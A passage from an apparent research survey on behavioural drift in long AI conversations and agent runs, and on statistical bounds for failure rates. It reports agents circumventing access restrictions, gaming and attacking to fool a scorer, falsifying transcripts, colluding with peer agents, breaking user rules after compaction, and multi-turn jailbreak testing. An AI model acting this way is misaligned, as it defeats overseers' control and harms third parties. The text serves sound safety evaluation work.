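Ding and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call an anchor. It consists of two user messages, each with a scripted reply, and takes up about 78 tokens. In the first message, the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. In the second, the user asks for single-line commands without commentary and gives an example. Inserting the anchor once after the session raised nearly every model's score almost to 3.

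To find out which part of the anchor caused its effect, the researchers wrote placebos that kept the four-message structure but didn't mention persona. One placebo asked for bare unit conversions. They tested the placebos on Sonnet 5 in ten sessions.

| Text inserted after the session | Mean score, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebos | 1.90–2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |

Any orderly exchange helped somewhat, and the reminder about persona added much more. The anchor's effect showed little sign of fading after 100 further messages. Giving the same instruction both before the session and just before the question worked equally well (2.99).

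These scores exaggerate the anchor's effect, because the reminder practically gives the model the answers. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will probably say so when asked which code it finds most beautiful. The anchor also does more than undo drift, since it raised Opus 4.1's score to 2.77, far above the 0.88 the model scored after filler.

A second experiment tested whether the anchor also repairs behaviour. Sonnet 5 had to produce four strict formats that the anchor never demonstrates, such as a table with exact column names. It succeeded 82.1% of the time with no insertion, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the unit-conversion placebo. The anchor raised the persona score by about 0.9 points more than the placebo did, so it should have fixed more formatting errors if a weakened persona had caused them. It fixed about as many, which suggests that the formatting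 errors and the change in persona probably need separate remedies. Near-perfect answers about being an AI assistant would therefore be poor evidence that an agent's actions are back to normal.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

Drift in an agent's goals is easier to score than drift in its manner when its actions show which goal it is pursuing. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a portfolio at a simulated investment firm. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, such as maximising profit. The agent then comes under pressure from news articles and colleagues' emails that favour a conflicting goal, such as cutting emissions, but it is never ordered to change goals. The researchers measured, with and without this pressure, the share of the budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its original goal. The drift score is the fall in that share,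 so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

Arike and colleagues found that all four models they tested drifted to some degree. With profit as the goal and a plain system prompt, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more forceful prompt, which called profit the agent's one and only goal, reduced drift in every model. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context.

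Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored the portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (A − M) / B

Here A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and B is the total budget. The score is 0 if all the money is in stocks that fit the goal and 1 if it is all in stocks that conflict with it. Over 30 steps of pressure, the newer models stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

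This is progress, but ten runs per model are too few for a strict bound. Even if none of the ten runs drifted, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the share of runs that would drift is 41% at 99% confidence. The researchers also used an especially explicit system prompt, and deployers may write less explicit ones.

### Taking over another agent's drift

The same models did worse when they took over a run in which another model had already drifted. Menon and colleagues took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten more steps under the original system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when starting fresh, continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually named the correct goal but often failed to bring the portfolio back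 into line with it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

Some of this may be confusion about the task. GPT-5-mini also failed to recover fully when the system prompt did not explicitly tell the agent to reinvest existing holdings. In another test, the agent had to pursue low emissions first and then switch to profit. Several models that took over after the switch put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the stocks bought in the first phase. If 60% of the portfolio is in profitable stocks and 40% is left over from the first phase, the drift score is 0.4, even if every recent purchase was correct. So the score can't distinguish an agent that has adopted the wrong goal from one that has failed to sell its old holdings.

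A model's own history can influence it in a similar way. The researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, and Claude with reasoning enabled did so in most cases.

A short test of obedience would not have predicted which models inherit drift from another model's history. When a user message contradicted the system prompt's goal, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models. Yet it was among the models most likely to drift when given GPT-4o mini's history.

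The experiment is limited because all the takeovers under pressure started from a single GPT-4o mini run. The effect of an inherited context also depended heavily on the setting when Menon and colleagues moved the test to a simulated emergency room. But even one such case shows that a model's record in the runs it starts is not enough to set a bound. Services sometimes switch models partway through a session, and agents hand unfinished work to one another, so a bound for such a system must cover contexts that the model did not write.

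Suppose a model drifts in one in 10,000 of the runs it starts itself, but in half of the runs it takes over from an agent that has already drifted. If 1% of its runs are such takeovers, it will drift in about 0.5% of all its runs, roughly fifty times the rate a tester would find by starting every run from scratch.

Most of the evidence on manner also comes from inherited contexts. Ding and colleagues compared 23 models on a single session produced by a Claude agent, so most of the models were given another model's transcript. How far those models would shift after their own work is unknown.

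### Collapses in a simulated business

An agent can also go wrong without outside pressure. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to order goods, restock the machine and set prices. Each task is simple, but a run can last 2,000 messages and use about 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the most recent 30,000 tokens and can save notes elsewhere.

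Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218, but it sold nothing in its worst run. In its shortest run, it assumed an order had arrived when it had not, and then could not stock the machine. It sent increasingly urgent emails, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. Both the agent's manner and its goal had changed, apparently because of an ordinary mistake about a delivery date. Its alarmed messages then became part of the context for later ones.

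Every model had runs that derailed, and models rarely recovered from the worst loops. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between these failures and when the context window filled up. This counts against the idea that agents fail mainly because they run out of memory. It also means that testers can't find a safe run length just by staying below the window's limit.

Five runs per model are too few to estimate the hazard of such a collapse precisely, and all of these models are now old. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer version of the test, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year, and a variant has several agents compete. In any version, though, an average profit would hide rare collapses.

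### Rules that are still in the context

Along with their hazard proof, Shen and colleagues report an experiment on rules that users state once and don't repeat. In their example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before it deletes anything. The agent complies. After many unrelated, harmless exchanges, the user asks it to resume, and it deletes emails without approval.

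The researchers built 103 scenarios of this kind in areas such as email, finance and file management. Each has a version with a short history and one with a long history of 56 to 160 turns. In each case the user either restates the rule when the task resumes or states it only in the earlier conversation. The researchers ran every version five times and checked both the agent's actions and the final state of the simulated system.

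GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs with a short history, whether or not the user restated the rule. With a long history, the rate was 1.0% if the user restated the rule and 12.4% if not. A tester who varied only the length of the history, or only whether the user restated the rule, could have missed the problem.

Shen and colleagues' main result uses a stricter measure, which counts a failure only if the agent safely completed a matching run in which the user restated the rule after the same long history. By this count, GPT-5.5 failed in 11.5% of pairs, and the seven models ranged from 6.8% for Kimi K2.6 to 27.8% for the small Qwen3.5-4B. The pairing changes little for GPT-5.5, since its separate rates for the two kinds of run would give about 11.0% if the runs in each pair were independent.

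The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, well within a current model's context window, so the model could still read the rule and a larger window would not have helped. Restating the rule did help. On Qwen3.5-4B, a system that finds relevant rules and restates them next to the task cut unsafe completions from 31.1% to 4.3%. With a further check on each action before it ran, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs. These runs were five repetitions of the same 103 scenarios, so they were not fully independent. Even if they had been, the 99% upper confidence limit on the rate of unsafe completions would be about 1%.

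### Rules that compaction removes

Compaction can remove a rule from the context entirely. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, then a series of harmless tasks, and then a request that the rule forbids. In one case, the rule forbids sending email outside the company, and the request is to send a contract to an external lawyer. A program checked whether the agent's final action broke the rule.

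With the full history in the context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke one in 30% of runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 did so in 59%, while GLM-5.1 never did. Chen had a judge read summaries from five of the models, including some from runs with an attack on the summary. The judge found that the rule had survived in 90 cases and disappeared in 315. The agents never broke the rule when it survived in the summary, but broke it in 38% of the cases where it had disappeared.

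The perfect record with the full history seems to conflict with the results of Shen and colleagues, who found frequent failures while the rule was still in the context. The contexts were similar in length where Chen reports a figure (5,900 tokens for GLM-5.1), and both studies tested models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen families. A likely reason for the difference is the type of request. Chen's agents received requests that the rule plainly forbids, whereas the inbox task is legitimate as long as the agent asks for approval first. Models may connect a forbidden request with an old rule more reliably than they recall an extra step in a permitted task, though neither study tested this.

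In Chen's experiment, the model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. This table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule, for 15 runs per combination:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe when it acted on its own summaries, but it broke the rule in more than half of its runs when the summary came from either of the other models. Chen attributes the failure to the summariser. The agent also makes some difference, since DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of runs with DeepSeek as the agent and 33% with Claude. This is another failure that depends on text the acting model may not have written.

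These results are compatible with the finding that compaction hardly changes an agent's manner. Evidence of manner is spread through the whole session, and almost any stretch of real agent work produces the shift that Ding and colleagues measured. A summary can therefore leave out most of the session and still produce that shift. But a rule may appear in only one sentence, and a summary that omits that sentence removes the rule. An agent could sound the same after compaction and no longer follow the user's instructions.

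Repeated compactions make a rule more likely to be lost. When Chen allowed summaries of 300 words, the rule survived 88% of the time, compared with 23% when summaries were limited to 15 words. If a rule had an 88% chance of surviving each compaction, independently of the others, and never returned once lost, it would have a 46% chance of surviving the six compactions in the long session that Ding and colleagues studied. That estimate is probably too low, because a rule that survives one compaction may be more likely to survive the next. Still, a test with a single compaction can't provide a bound for a session with six.

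The effect of compaction also depended on the type of rule. It raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not deleting a production database. A refusal to speak as a mass murderer presumably comes mostly from training, so compaction may do little to weaken it. Compaction is more likely to weaken a deployer's own restrictions on which characters the model plays. If the maker of a children's reading tutor bans all villains through an ordinary message, a summary might drop the ban, and the model would then play a villain if asked.

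Deployers have fairly simple ways to protect such a rule. In a test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. Another method, which Chen calls constraint pinning, copies the rule back into the context after every compaction, adding about 47 tokens. No model broke a pinned rule in 189 runs, which gives a 99% upper limit of 2.8% on the violation rate if the runs were independent. Pinning only helps if the software identifies the rule as one to keep, and Chen reports that simple versions can still fail.

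A bound for a long agent run therefore has to specify the harness as well as the model, including what the harness preserves and which model writes the summaries. If a deployer changes the summarisation prompt, the old failure rate may no longer apply, even though the model is the same. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, argues that capability also depends on the harness, since the same model can complete longer tasks in a better one.

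## Observations of deployed systems

Records of deployed systems can show how models drift outside designed experiments. Real people do things that simulated users may not, and real tasks contain obstacles that nobody planned. But observers control much less than experimenters do, and most of the records belong to the companies that run the systems.

### A care assistant that left its protocol

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 80 people aged 65 to 80 talked to a voice assistant called ARC over three days. ARC was a research prototype built on a 2024 speech model from OpenAI. The six types of session included a mood check, a lesson in memory strategies and a conversation about the person's past. Each type had a protocol that set out what ARC should cover and avoid. The sessions lasted six minutes on average.

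The researchers defined "drift" as a response that departed from the protocol, and they grouped consecutive drifting responses into episodes. Functional drift, in which ARC did something that the type of session ruled out, appeared in 54% of episodes. For example, coping advice was ruled out during the mood check, which was meant only for assessment. ARC crossed a boundary set for the session in 37% of episodes and departed from the procedure in 12%, for instance by ending too early or bundling unrelated questions.

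None of these labels means that ARC took on a new personality. An assistant that offers coping tips when it should only ask questions is arguably acting like the default Assistant, so some of this drift may resemble the fading of assigned characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured.

### From drifting responses to drifting sessions

A language model labelled 4,338 responses from 449 sessions and marked 455 responses (10.5%) as drift. The marked responses came from 160 sessions (36%).

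The average session had about 9.7 responses. If every session had that length and every response drifted independently with the same probability, the share of sessions with drift would be:

1 − (1 − 0.105)^9.7 ≈ 66%

This is nearly twice the observed share. The union bound is even looser, because the risks add up to 455/449, or 101%, and a share can't exceed 100% anyway.

Part of the gap comes from simplifications in the calculation. Session lengths varied, and allowing for that would lower the prediction to roughly 63%. Drift was also far more common in some types of session than in others. A separate calculation for each type, still assuming equal lengths within each type, predicts drift in 57% of sessions overall.

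| Session type | Responses that drifted | Sessions with drift, if responses were independent | Sessions with drift, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Wellness | 24.4% | 94% | 57% |
| Memory and Thinking Check-In | 11.5% | 61% | 42% |
| Memory and Thinking Skills | 11.4% | 78% | 47% |
| Mental Health Check-In | 7.9% | 50% | 38% |
| Social Wellness | 5.2% | 38% | 16% |
| Exploring Your Past | 2.0% | 19% | 13% |

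The prediction is too high for every type of session, so failures cluster even among sessions of the same type. They also come in runs. The 455 drifting responses formed 214 episodes, so at least 53% were followed by another drifting response. After a response that kept to the protocol, the next one drifted about 5% of the time.

The sum of the response-level risks equals the true session-level risk multiplied by the average number of failures in a failing session. Here that average was 455/160, or about 2.8. If a much rarer failure clustered in the same way, a rate of one in a million per response would mean about 3.4 in a million per session, while the union bound would be 9.7 in a million. Nobody knows whether rare and severe failures cluster like this.

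The same data also show how a response-level rate can be too low. In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and peaked after the midpoint but before the end. In Physical Wellness sessions, it rose from 3% of responses in the first tenth of the session to 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. A tester who measured only opening responses and applied that rate of about 3% to every response would predict drift in 26% of these sessions, but it occurred in 57%.

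This late peak contrasts with the coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, where most of the change in manner came early. The protocols may explain some of the difference. A Physical Wellness session starts with the person's goals and habits and then moves on to an action plan, so ARC probably had more chances to overstep later. The late peak would then reflect those extra chances rather than the length of the conversation.

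All of these figures depend on an unreliable model judge. In 12 sessions that people also labelled, the judge found only 15 of the 30 drifting responses, though it raised no false alarms. The true drift rate could therefore be about twice the reported one. The clustering could also be partly an artefact, if the judge tended to miss all the drift in some sessions and catch all of it in others. For this reason, Viranda and colleagues treat their drift results as exploratory.

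### OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation with ChatGPT grows longer. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

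OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice, since a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. But OpenAI gave no failure rates, so the statement doesn't show how quickly the hazard rises or how many conversations are affected.

Two months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long conversations. It had built these conversations from real-world scenarios and selected them because the model was likely to fail in them.

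The implications of the 5% figure depend on whether it counts conversations or responses. If up to 5% of conversations contain a failure, the figure is already a trajectory-level rate. If 5% of responses fail independently, about 64% of conversations with 20 responses contain a failure. Clustering like ARC's would lower that share considerably.

Because the cases were deliberately chosen to be hard, the 5% is also not an estimate for ordinary traffic. OpenAI warns about this, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* repeats the warning for new tests of emotional reliance and mental health, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but to turn them into a distributional bound, a developer would need to know how often each kind of case arises and how often the model fails in it.

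OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If failures happened only in replies to those messages, ChatGPT could fail in one of every 500 such replies and still average one failure per million replies overall. A provider could truthfully report the overall rate even though failures were far more common for the people most at risk, so a bound on this kind of failure should cover sensitive conversations separately.

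Experts don't fully agree on which responses count as failures. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so any very low failure rate will depend heavily on whose judgement defines failure.

The results can also change quickly between versions, as Ding and colleagues found for the manner of coding agents. On more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated test scored the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as 27% compliant with the company's own criteria for desired behaviour, and the October version as 92%.

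### When the model makes too little of the past

Long conversations can also go wrong because the model fails to connect a request with something the user said earlier. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes requests that look ordinary on their own but mean something different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. A model that treated every message as the start of a new chat would show no persona drift but could still answer such a request dangerously.

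Remedies for drift could make this failure worse. Clearing the context removes text that may have pulled the model out of character, but also removes the warning signs. To retain some of that information, OpenAI uses a separate model to write short factual notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time.

OpenAI reports that, in tests of long single conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures don't give a bound without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but a false note could still affect a later conversation.

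The notes also mean a trajectory can span several chats. If text from one chat can affect the next, starting a new chat doesn't fully reset the system, and a bound on single conversations doesn't cover a user's whole history with it.

### Limiting the length of a conversation

Another remedy is to end the conversation before the risk of drift rises. Microsoft did this in February 2023, after its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened and unsettled users in long exchanges. The company limited each session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, then relaxed the limits over the following weeks.

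A cap shortens the horizon that a bound has to cover, and testers can cheaply sample the contexts that arise within five turns.

However, the cap did not prevent failures in the opening turns. A user could also still take 50 turns in a day by holding ten five-turn sessions, each of which started with a fresh context.

Limiting session length can make a system much less useful. Stopping ARC's Physical Wellness sessions halfway would have avoided the peak in drift, but also cut off much of the planning the sessions were meant to lead to. A five-turn limit would defeat the main purpose of coding agents that take thousands of steps. ChatGPT instead suggests a break during very long sessions, but users can continue, so there is no fixed horizon.

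### What real chat logs can show

Replies that each look harmless can together reinforce a delusion. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. In August 2025, the company conceded that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could subtly reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

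Chat logs can show how harmful conversations develop, but rarely how common they are. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 1,000 users would on average contain fewer than one such person. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to look for logs from people who already believe that a chatbot harmed them. These logs can show how a user and a model encourage each other, but they leave out everyone who had a similar conversation and came to no harm.

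Causes are also hard to identify from logs. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of conversations on companion apps such as Replika. One of these studies linked harm less to inaccurate content than to how the chatbot related to the user, including by validating harmful beliefs and discouraging relationships with other people. But in natural conversations, people who talk for longer also tend to reveal different things in a different order. If the chatbot validates a belief at turn 80, the cause could be the latest message, the 79 turns before it, or the kind of person who stays for 80 turns.

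To separate these influences, Kwok and colleagues again used simulated users. They defined levels of disclosure, from public facts about oneself, through preferences and personal meaning, to emotional vulnerability. They then gave models matched messages after different conversation histories. For example, a user might disclose something vulnerable after building up to it gradually, or in a conversation that had been equally intimate throughout. The researchers ran 126 conversations per model for each pattern of disclosure.

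The models' responses differed with the conversation history, most clearly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's way of seeing things. The differences tracked the total amount of deep disclosure so far, rather than its order or its deepest moment. Most of the initial differences were still detectable after four shallow turns, though smaller.

In these experiments, the earlier conversation affected the response even when the latest message was matched, which helps with a question that the regression by Lu and colleagues left open. Sending late messages from real logs in fresh chats will therefore probably give the wrong failure rate. The size of the error is unclear because the experiments measured relational behaviour rather than severe failures.

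Kwok and colleagues also compared the models with people who offered emotional support in an existing set of conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed from the human supporters most consistently when the user stepped back from an intimate subject. A test in which the user's distress only increases would miss this.

### Agents that don't give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work on its own for long periods. When it met a technical restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the public benchmark's instructions were to publish them. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access and then published the results.

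Persistence alone can cause more failures. If each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success, a model that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. This increase requires no change in the model's character or in its chance of success per attempt.

OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures, and the company paused internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents. It had also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. That finding agrees with the experiments by Shen and colleagues, in which agents broke rules that the user had stated many turns earlier.

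OpenAI also changed what it monitors. Checks on single actions had failed when each step could look acceptable but the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The new monitor reads the whole trajectory so far and can pause the run and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

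These results are encouraging, but replaying known incidents mostly tests for failures OpenAI has already seen. The company also reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. Without the number and length of the runs, readers can't use that record to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine about 1,300 transcripts. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

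OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed because of flaws in the test. They looked for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

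A response-level bound would be of little use here. An agent's context included requests and assignments from hundreds of other agents, which a test of one agent working alone would not produce. The danger came partly from text that the acting agent had not written, as in the experiments by Menon and colleagues, where agents took over a run that had already gone wrong. The failures were also far from independent, so counting 700 agents that joined one coordinated attack as 700 separate observations would be a mistake. The natural unit for a bound is therefore the whole group of agents.

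The evidence has gaps. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and found that these agents often made mistakes and adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise.

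### A changed character or a steady goal?

Much of the agents' behaviour looks like the steady pursuit of a goal, a passing score. Their cheating, their attack and their attempts to falsify records all served that goal. METR found that when agents gave reasons for tampering with their transcripts, the aim was always to fool the scorer rather than people. The long-running model in OpenAI's post was similarly open, and in one case told the user that it was working around a security check.

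Other behaviour is harder to explain in this way. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, so that the others could learn from the result. An agent that gives up its score for the group has departed from its assigned goal, and it may have adopted new loyalties. Training could also explain this behaviour. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have treated messages from the group as instructions.

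Over 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes a passage about one agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. The transcripts alone can't show whether the agents that joined were willing from the start or became willing during the run.

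Researchers could help settle this by giving a fresh agent the same impossible task and the same opportunity to cheat, without the long history. If it cheated about as often, there would be little reason to attribute the cheating to drift. They could also copy an agent's context at several points in the run and give each copy an unrelated task in which dishonesty would bring no advantage. An agent whose character had changed should still be dishonest in the new task, whereas one that had cheated only to get a passing score should not. Removing the other agents' messages from the copied context would show how much of the change depended on them.

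Researchers can't currently run these tests on the main model in the attack. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it. The cause may also lie in training, which was outside the scope of METR's investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

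The answer affects which tests a developer needs. If the agents were disposed to cheat from the start, short tests could reveal that disposition if they included an impossible task and a tempting way to cheat. If the disposition developed during the run, only tests with long histories, and in this case with other agents' messages, would reveal it.

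## Statistical bounds from sampled trajectories

A developer can turn long test runs into a bound by treating each whole trajectory as one trial. The developer draws a user or task from a stated distribution, runs the model to the full horizon, and has a judge decide whether a failure occurred at any point. The number of failing trajectories then bounds the failure rate per trajectory. This bound holds however the turns within a trajectory depend on one another and however many contexts are possible. But the trajectories have to be independent of each other, so a group of agents that exchange messages counts as one trial.

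### From a count to a limit

Suppose x of n trajectories fail. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate p at which x or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the probability of exactly k failures is

C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trajectories from n. The tester adds up these probabilities for k = 0 to x and finds the p that makes the sum 0.05.

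With no failures in n trajectories, only one term of the binomial sum remains, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The limit is therefore about 3/n, so 300 trajectories without a failure give a limit of about 1%.

This limit is one-sided, so it assigns the whole 5% chance of error to true rates above the limit. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which assigns half of that chance to rates below the interval, so its upper limit after n clean trajectories is about 3.7/n.

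A few failures don't ruin the test, but they make it longer:

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit | Trajectories needed for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |

The tester has to choose n in advance. A model whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of completing 3 million conversations without a failure. If the tester responds to a single failure by extending the test to 4.7 million conversations, the model gets a second chance to pass, and the total chance of a false certificate rises to about 7.6%.

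Testing many versions of a model causes the same problem. If a developer tests 20 versions that all fail once in a million conversations, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the 3-million-conversation test by luck.

### What one in a million costs

Three million clean conversations of 50 turns each contain 150 million responses. At an average of 300 tokens per response and $10 per million tokens, the responses alone would cost $450,000. The simulated users, the judge and the repeated reading of long contexts would add to that. A large developer could afford this for one model and one population of users. For agent runs of 10,000 steps, the same limit would take 30 billion steps, so a developer would probably have to settle for a weaker limit, such as 1%.

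The conversations also have to cover enough different users and topics. The drift experiment by Lu and colleagues had 400 combinations of user character and topic. Running each combination 7,500 times would produce 3 million conversations, but the resulting bound would apply only to the average failure rate over those 400. If one real user in a thousand has an unusual trait that makes the model fail, a random sample of 400 users has a 67% chance of including no one with that trait. To bound the failure rate for the population, the tester should draw a new user for every conversation.

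### When the judge misses failures

Suppose the judge misses a fraction m of the failing trajectories. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags failures at a rate of p(1 − m). A test with no flags limits this lower rate to 3/n, so the limit on the true rate is:

p ≤ 3 / (n · (1 − m))

The judge in the ARC care-assistant study missed half of the drifting responses that people had found. If a judge missed half of all failing conversations, bounding the failure rate at one in a million would require 6 million sampled conversations instead of 3 million.

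The miss rate is uncertain because the ARC figure comes from only 30 drifting responses. Even if those were independent, the 95% interval for m would run from 31% to 69%. At the upper end, the tester would need about 9.6 million clean conversations. Narrowing this interval is hard for a very rare failure because the tester has few real examples to show the judge, and staged examples may be easier to recognise.

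A judge that reads responses one at a time may catch a larger share of failing trajectories than of failing responses. If it misses each failing response independently with probability one half, it will miss all three failures in a conversation only one time in eight. But if it can't recognise a kind of failure at all, m is 1 for that kind and a larger sample won't help.

False alarms are easier to handle, because people can review whatever the judge flags. One false alarm per thousand responses would add up to 150,000, which is still far less to read than all the conversations.

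### Certified intervals for five-question conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, applied Clopper–Pearson intervals to whole conversations. Their framework, C3LLM, started from 68 harmful goals in a public benchmark. Of these, 28 concerned chemical or biological weapons and similar dangers, and 40 concerned cybercrime. For each goal, language models proposed related people or books and wrote milder questions about them. For the goal of learning how to build a bomb, for instance, one question might be about Alfred Nobel's main contribution to history.

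This produced 100 questions per goal, which form the nodes of a graph. The software links two questions if their meanings are similar but not nearly identical, measured by an embedding similarity between 0.4 and 0.8. It then draws conversations of five different questions in one of four ways:

- **Random with jailbreaks:** The questions are independent of the links, and each has a 20% chance of coming after a jailbreak prompt.
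- **Plain path:** Each question is linked to the next.
- **Targeted path:** The questions are linked, and the last one is close to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive:** After an answer, the software favours linked questions closer to the goal. After a refusal, it favours questions further away.

The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each combination of goal, distribution and model. GPT-4o judged whether any response revealed the harmful information. The table gives the median lower and upper limits of the two-sided 95% intervals for two of the distributions.

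| Model | Chemical and biological, plain path | Chemical and biological, adaptive | Cybercrime, plain path | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–11% | 1–14% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0–11% | 0–11% | 12–37% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7–29% | 10–34% | 23–51% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12–36% | 15–40% | 26–55% | 39–68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22–50% | 21–49% | 47–75% | 54–81% |
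| Mistral Large | 32–61% | 45–74% | 40–69% | 57–83% |

The highest median interval, 72% to 94%, was for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime questions with random jailbreaks. A lower limit this high is strong evidence that a model is unsafe against such users, as long as the judge raises few false alarms. The upper limits are much less useful for showing that a model is safe, because even with no failures in 50 conversations, the upper limit is 7.1%, about 71,000 times the one-in-a-million target.

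Wang and colleagues also compared the conversations with single questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower limit for conversations exceeded the single-question failure rate by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 cybercrime combinations. Much of that difference could come from the model having five chances to fail in each conversation. A model that failed on 10% of single questions would fail at least once in 41% of five-question conversations, even if the earlier questions had no effect. When they used fixed five-question sequences for the comparison instead, the lower limit exceeded the failure rate by that margin in only 22 combinations.

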